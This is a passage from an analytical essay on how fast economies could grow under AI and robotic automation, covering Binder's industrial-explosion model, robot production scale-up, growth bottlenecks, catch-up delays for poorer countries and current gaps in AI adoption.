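Binder's economy grows faster than the 18 per cent example mainly because it reinvests everything. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 1 increases growth in the example to 43 per cent. His economy also gets more output from its capital because it concentrates on machinery, metals, construction and energy rather than consumer goods and services. Matching the second row of the table with *d* at 0.07 would require a *q* of about 0.63 if plants run as they do now, or 0.86 if they run round the clock.

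No country has come close to reinvesting all its output. China invested 44 per cent in 2009. With *s* at 0.44 and *q* at 0.63, growth would be about 21 per cent a year. Binder expects countries and companies to invest more than this to avoid falling behind their rivals. If they reinvested half, he calculates, output would still double every 20 months. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how much people would choose to reinvest in an economy unlike any that has existed, which can't be determined from the production data.

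These growth rates also describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output today, compared with 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, using energy output to measure the economy's size. On Binder's most plausible assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half as long. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even in his model, growth in the first few years would be faster than in any catch-up on record but not explosive.

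Physical output also differs from GDP, which weights goods and services by their prices. Suppose machine-made goods account for 40 per cent of spending, and the other 60 per cent goes on services that people still provide and whose output doesn't grow. If the output of goods doubles, GDP rises by about 40 per cent. But if the goods then become so cheap that they account for only 10 per cent of spending, the next doubling adds just 10 per cent. The economist Phil Trammell argues more generally in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP is not a quantity. Binder avoids converting his results into GDP, so they don't directly predict the 30 per cent growth in world output that most definitions of explosive growth require.

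### Whether every new plant would work

All the growth in Binder's model comes from copying existing plants. Each new plant has to match the average American plant in its industry, so the model assumes that everyone building a plant has the know-how to run it. Binder says in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers has already been done. But his model also requires AI that could transfer know-how from one plant to another, and the evidence for that is mixed.

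In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers the opposite possibility, that AI helps average plants catch up with better ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. But if established American plants differ this much, some new plants could also end up well below average.

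His main reply to concerns about slow adoption is that it would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains.

This is a good reply if the delay happens only once, but less so if every new plant takes time to become productive. Each generation of plants would then start late, and growth would be slower for as long as that continued. In a simplified model from the same part of Binder's series, growth with a delay of *T* years satisfies

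*g* = *G* × *e*^(−*gT*)

where *G* is growth without the delay. The table starts from his rate of 79 per cent, which assumes that plants run round the clock and everything is reinvested. It uses continuous rates, so 69 per cent growth doubles output in a year.

| Delay before each new plant produces anything | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 49% | 1.4 |
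| 3 years | 31% | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 24% | 2.9 |

Soviet experts trained some Chinese steelworkers for about three years, but the plants kept producing meanwhile, so the three-year row probably overstates the effect of training. Even so, growth in that row is far above the followers' record. If the economy also reinvested only half of its output, growth would fall to about 20 per cent. If new plants also reached only 60 per cent of normal efficiency, it would fall to about 13 per cent. Only a combination of problems, each of which has historical precedents, would therefore bring growth back near the speed of past catch-up.

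The third part of Binder's series allows for some of this by giving each industry its own construction delay, with extra time to bring complicated plants such as chip factories into operation. But he assumes that AI would match the fastest times anyone has achieved and remove all regulatory delays. TSMC took about three years to build and equip its first Arizona plant, even though it already had experts and a working process.

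Chips could be a particular problem because AI workers run on them. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, so extra investment could make up for long lead times. But an industry that needs little of the economy's capital can still be hard to copy, as China's attempts to reproduce ASML's machines show. Another commenter suggested that less advanced chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, which might help if AI could run on them efficiently enough.

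A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely one is. This seems right, because the tables record what a working plant needs, not how often people succeed in building another.

### How quickly factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at the start of this process by asking what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. They assume ordinary people run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

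By one estimate, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. That pace is a poor guide to future growth because output is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and had been doubling only every eight years.

Some industries have grown much faster in wartime. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing by 25 per cent a year to nearly tripling each year. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Denain and Rivière conclude from such cases that production of mature types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months if demand surged.

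These examples show that an individual industry can grow much faster than 10 per cent a year, even with human workers. But they don't show that a whole economy can, because wartime industries expanded by taking factories, workers and materials from other industries. Carmakers, for example, switched to making military vehicles.

A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if builders hurry, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire current output, they would have enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

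Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, annual output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would be possible only if things went unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, so a shortage of workers would hardly limit this stage.

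In Binder's model, the number of robots in use passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run round the clock. He considers this broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimates, and the two are compatible if production goes well. But Epoch AI's estimates cover only the early expansion, so they can't support his claim that the number would reach hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

### Other bottlenecks

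Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

One of their arguments, like Binder's, needs no new technology beyond the AI itself. They calculate that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

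where *s* is again the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost of enough computing power to match a human brain at about $15,000, which would require investing only about 20 per cent. But if an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to invest everything. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, which helps their case, but nobody knows how much an AI system would need to do every job.

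Another of their arguments doesn't require full automation. It resembles the earlier calculation in which AI took over half of all tasks, but here the displaced workers and other resources move to the share of tasks *f* that remains. Output is then multiplied by

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. The table compares a value from Erdil and Besiroglu's plausible range with the lower value implied by Charles Jones's example.

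| Share of tasks that machines can't do | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.5 | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 16 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 100 | 18 |

Besiroglu similarly told Clancy that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The growth rate would depend on how long this took. A hundredfold rise would mean growth of 26 per cent a year if it took 20 years, or about 10 per cent if it took 50. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out that if all tasks are essential, total production stays finite even if output of some of them is infinite. This source of growth would run out once automation stopped spreading.

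In Binder's simpler version of the argument, if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and someone would probably have automated the last tasks by then. At one doubling a year, that would take just over four years. This may be too short to retrain people if the remaining work takes years of practice, because someone who has just left an office job can't replace an experienced furnace operator.

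The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises models of this kind because growth continues indefinitely in them only if doubling capital exactly doubles output. If it raises output by even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually stop growth. This is correct in the long run, but it matters less over a decade or two. If doubling capital raised output by 93 per cent instead of 100, output per unit of capital would fall by only about 11 per cent while the capital stock grew tenfold. The essay's doubts about whether demand would keep up are harder to answer, because they concern what people would want to buy and how much they would invest.

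Scarce natural resources would slow the growth of Binder's economy but not stop it. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and cited Britain's failure to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. The French cotton mills complicate this example, because many stayed very unproductive for years after British designs arrived.

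Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that, even with bottlenecks, growth accelerated more easily in Epoch's later model than its researchers had expected. They describe this as a qualitative lesson, not a forecast. The result is mainly evidence about what follows from the assumptions of growth models, which don't include the difficulty of getting an unfamiliar industrial plant to work.

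### How much of the ceiling argument survives

Past catch-up growth doesn't set a general ceiling of 10 per cent, because the economies that were catching up could not manufacture workers. A fully automated economy could, so it could grow faster than China did even without raising its productivity. Past catch-up is a much better guide to a period in which AI provides plenty of ideas and office work but people still do most of the physical work. In that period, adding machines would still bring diminishing returns, and new workers would still need training.

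Even under full automation, the followers' difficulties with new plants still matter. Suppose the economy reinvests half of its output and runs its plants round the clock, with *q* at 0.86 and *d* at 0.07. To grow by 30 per cent a year, it would have to build new plants and bring them into full production within about a year on average. Even with no delay, the new plants would need to be about three quarters as efficient as the originals. Some factories in China are already built that quickly. Binder's calculation leaves open the part of the ceiling argument about whether AI could make new plants run well that soon in industry after industry.

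## Whether other countries would keep pace with an AI leader

Suppose that one country does get its automated plants running, and another follows exactly the same path ten years later. The follower then always has the income that the leader had ten years before. If both grow at the rate *g*, compounded continuously, and the delay is *D* years, then

leader's income ÷ follower's income = *e*^(*gD*)

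If a country is ten years behind the leader, the leader's income is about 1.2 times as high as its own when both grow at 2 per cent a year, about 6 times at 18 per cent, and about 20 times at 30 per cent. A country can therefore stay the same number of years behind while its income falls much further behind the leader's as growth speeds up.

### A model of delayed automation

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by Latham-Proença, builds on this arithmetic. It compares two futures for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, in which automation speeds up their countries' growth either at the same time as the frontier's or ten years later.

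The model treats production as many separate tasks, such as welding a joint or filing taxes. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, firms automate harder tasks, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest remain. In the model's frontier economy, this transition takes 15 years and raises growth from 2 to 18 per cent a year.

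Poorer countries automate each task later. Machines cost more to use there, because loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. They also save less money, because wages are low. The delay is

*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

where *h* is the number of years it takes for machine costs to halve, and *R* is how many times less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. If *h* is three years and *R* is 10, the delay is about ten years.

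In one of Latham-Proença's examples, a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle but $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it becomes worth using in Lilongwe about 15 years later than in Seattle. But comparing wages overstates the difference in the cost of getting the same work done, since workers in poor countries often do less work in the same time. If the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much as the one in Seattle, the delay would be about ten years.

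Nobody has measured *R*, so Latham-Proença relies mainly on history. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones. He adds a few years to that lag because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively, and he takes delays of 15 or 20 years seriously too.

Incomes end up 4.95 times as high with immediate adoption as with a ten-year delay. The ratio is below 6 because the delay postpones only the extra 16 percentage points of annual growth, and *e*^1.6 is 4.95. The table gives the ratio under other assumptions, once the gap has stopped widening.

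| Share of people's present tasks that machines take over | Frontier growth afterwards | Ratio, 5-year delay | Ratio, 10-year delay | Ratio, 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 4.95 | 25 |

Countries can fall behind and still get richer. The model's equations imply that over 25 years, average income in these countries would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 with the delay and to about $108,000 without it. With no AI boost, it would reach only about $7,800.

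The formula for *D* also makes a long delay less likely if AI progresses very fast. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would fall from ten years to five. Latham-Proença acknowledges that his model can't easily produce both a very fast transition at the frontier and a long delay elsewhere. But some causes of delay, such as the time needed to build a power grid, wouldn't shrink just because robots got cheaper.

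### Objections to the model

Latham-Proença answers people who think he expects too much or too little of AI. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. He replies that his 18 per cent figure applies only to full automation, and that anyone who expects less can assume that machines take over a smaller share of tasks. He concedes more to the objection that AI might automate only office work, because poor countries could then specialise in physical work and his main point would matter much less. That objection deserves a lot of weight for the next few years, since robots still often fail at unfamiliar tasks.

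Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought a ten-year delay was too optimistic. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, so Mali has not just followed Britain's path with a delay. Andersen also pointed out that the countries that did catch up used low wages to start exporting, and AI might automate the jobs they relied on. Latham-Proença agrees that his model is probably too optimistic in assuming that every country eventually gets the same boost. If automation in a poor country stopped at 75 per cent, its extra growth would be about 10 percentage points instead of 16, and the gap with the leader would keep widening.

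Others think AI itself could shorten the delay. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers might rely on AI advice instead. Latham-Proença calls this a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh expensive machines, low wages and missing infrastructure. The evidence from the Chinese steel plants is consistent with that doubt, since even their long-run gain from Soviet training was far smaller than a fivefold gap in income.

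He also considers whether trade or regulation could narrow the gap. Frontier economies would demand more minerals and energy, and their people would travel more, but robots would also make those economies' factories more competitive. Strict rules in rich countries could slow the leaders, though he expects rivalry between the United States, China and Europe to limit this.

Another objection is that the gap might not last. In his model it stops widening after 25 years but never closes. It could shrink if growth at the frontier slowed, or if poor countries began to grow faster than rich ones. He thinks poor countries would do so only if growth came from ideas, which they can copy freely, rather than from machines, which somebody has to pay for.

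### Whether the gains come in machines or in ideas

Full automation could remove one of the usual reasons for convergence. Diminishing returns normally give investors a reason to build where machines are scarce. If machines also supply the labour, a new robot factory produces no more in a poor country than in a rich one, and it may produce less if the power often fails. Binder's calculation also supports Latham-Proença's assumption, because the economy in that calculation grows very fast just by building more of the plants it already has.

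The assumption fits software less well. Open AI models trail the best closed ones by months. A firm in a poor country can use an open model without paying for years of research, though it still has to pay for computing.

Even for robots, the falling costs that drive the model come partly from new ideas, and late buyers benefit from them. If costs halve every three years, a machine costs about a tenth as much after ten years. A country that waited only because its wages were low could then buy machines for a tenth of what the leader had paid and build up its stock faster than the leader did. The model leaves this out. But a country that waited because machines cost ten times as much to install and run there would gain no such advantage. The assumption is therefore most convincing for countries with expensive credit and unreliable power, and less so for countries with good infrastructure and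 low wages.

### What faster frontier growth does to learning

The Nelson–Phelps and logistic models focus on how fast a country learns rather than what machines cost. Suppose AI raises frontier growth to 10 per cent a year, while followers' learning speed (φ in the Nelson–Phelps model and *c* in the logistic one) stays at 5 per cent. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower settles at one third of the frontier's technology level, compared with 71 per cent when the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year. In the logistic model, the follower's level relative to the frontier falls towards zero, because its technology can never improve by more than 5 per cent a year. A country that began at 60 per cent of the frontier would be at 12 per cent after 25 years and 3 per cent after 50.

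AI would have to raise the learning speed to prevent this. The table shows where a follower ends up if the frontier grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Learning speed | Nelson–Phelps model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% of the frontier | Falls behind without limit |
| 10% | 50% | Still falls behind, but ever more slowly |
| 15% | 60% | 33% |
| 25% | 71% | 60% |

In the logistic model, the country's learning speed has to more than double to stop it from falling ever further behind. In both models, learning speed has to rise fivefold for the country to be as close to the frontier as it would have been with slow frontier growth.

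In the customer-support study, new staff with the AI assistant learned about three times as fast as those without it. If a whole country learned three times as fast, it would settle at a third of the frontier in the logistic model. That is probably too hopeful, since the support staff already had computers, colleagues and a working company.

Besides speeding up learning, AI teachers might make up for a poor country's shortage of local experts. The country's learning would then be closer to what the Nelson–Phelps model describes, and even a learning speed of 1 per cent would keep it at 9 per cent of a frontier growing by 10 per cent a year. This is still a very poor outcome, but the country would no longer fall behind without limit. Avoiding that would depend on the AI having the relevant know-how and on the country keeping access to it.

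### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a leader whose growth keeps accelerating after full automation, because more output pays for more AI workers and robots. He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years and *k* is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose one country is twice as large as another and starts out growing by 4 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows by 2. After 20 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times the size. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, so it can only describe a limited period.

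Trade changes the argument because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or group of countries would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach this share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But Britain's share never came close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

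No country makes everything it needs. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to make ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a leader might accept such a loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster and could soon recover. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually. If a group of countries left the others behind, its members might worry that some of them would later leave the rest of the group behind too, though he thinks a shared ideology or binding agreements could prevent that.

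He thinks a much stronger objection is that other countries would copy the leader. They could take products apart, train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI, and learn from what the leader's companies publish or announce. To prevent this, the leading government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would make its own people poorer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks this is most likely if America and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

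An American leader in AI would also need foreign factories and workers, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems instruct German workers, who use German machines to build robots. Those robots and the ones they build next are in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the work, German companies might keep much of the profit.

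This makes it quite likely that much of the new industry would be outside the leading country, but it might still depend on the leader. If an American company or the US government cut off the AI that ran German factories, those factories could end up like the Chinese steel plants that had Soviet machines but no training. They would be safer if they had trained their own staff, or could switch to another supplier whose AI was nearly as good.

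### Whether reverse engineering could keep up

In a LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it. By then the product would be obsolete. Davidson replied that followers would use AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than invention, since a copier starts with more clues.

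The reader had assumed that followers would have much worse AI. Davidson had imagined China six months behind America, with European firms using both countries' systems. The reader thought that during very rapid progress, AI six months behind might do research about 100 times more slowly. Davidson accepted that German firms using Chinese AI might then be unable to keep up. But he expected them to get AI nearly as good as the leader's once software progress slowed, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Competing American companies might also rent them the best AI in the meantime.

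How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast the physical economy grows. If output doubled every year, roughly as in Binder's calculation, a follower six months behind would have an economy 1.4 times smaller than if it had kept pace. It would be 4 times smaller if output doubled every three months, and 64 times smaller if output doubled every month. AI that did research 100 times faster would not by itself make output double every month, because someone would still have to build the factories. The reader expected factories to speed up enormously as well, while Davidson doubted that they would double in less than three months so soon.

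Davidson also pointed out that the leader would grow faster with the help of companies such as ASML. These companies could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. The reader replied that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its suppliers and staff to switch sides. China's attempt to build an EUV machine suggests that hiring former staff is a slow way to replace a company like ASML, although a much more capable AI might learn more from them.

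### Who uses AI now

German factories already have reliable power and skilled workers, which many poorer countries lack. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and from Key4biz's *L’Italia al 26° posto per l’uso dell’AI generativa secondo Microsoft*. "North" and "South" are the richer and poorer groups of countries.

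| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share relative to South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. If use in the South keeps rising by 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's late-2025 level a little over three years after the North did. That delay is much shorter than ten years, but these figures cover only whether people use AI at all.

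Individual countries differ widely from these averages. In the second quarter, 73.3 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). In the first quarter, the share was about 15 per cent in Botswana, 10.1 per cent in Nigeria, 8.7 per cent in Kenya, and below 8 per cent in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Use is also lower in countries whose languages AI handles badly, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

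These estimates are rough because they rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). They may therefore miss many people who use AI only on a phone. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to count more services in its next edition, which should raise China's figure in particular. The United States ranks only 21st, although its companies make many of the leading models, so a high share of users isn't the same as a lead in technology or production.

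### Use that raises output

Microsoft's data treat someone who asks a chatbot one question as a user, the same as an accountant who works with AI all day. The gap looks much larger in data on how much people use AI. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page cites Anthropic data in which usage scores for its assistant, Claude, are ten times lower in poorer countries than in high-income ones. The data cover only one company's product, but the pattern resembles what Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies, which reached poor countries before people there began to use them intensively.

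Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate that AI now saves working time worth about $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. In developing economies, a small group of professionals does most of the AI work. How much the saved time adds to output depends on what people do with it.

In *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), an IMF paper that Latham-Proença cites, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's productivity by between 0.2 and 2.1 per cent over the next decade, and its GDP by at most about 4 per cent in total. The 0.2 per cent estimate assumes that the region's present shortages of electricity, internet access and skills continue. Schindler called a gain that small over ten years "a rounding error" in an interview reported in Polity's *AI could lift sub-Saharan Africa economy* (2026).

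These estimates don't contradict the Coefficient Giving model. With a ten-year delay, poor countries in that model get no boost in the first decade, and the IMF economists did not assume full automation. The tenfold difference between their lower and upper figures also suggests that people need more than access to AI to use it well.

Farming may be a partial exception. Schindler and colleagues report that AI advice sent to farmers' phones, sometimes by ordinary text message, has raised yields and incomes by more than 10 per cent in some projects. The farmers didn't have to buy robots or wait for a factory to be built. But even a one-time gain of 20 per cent would equal only about one year's growth in an economy growing by 18 per cent a year.
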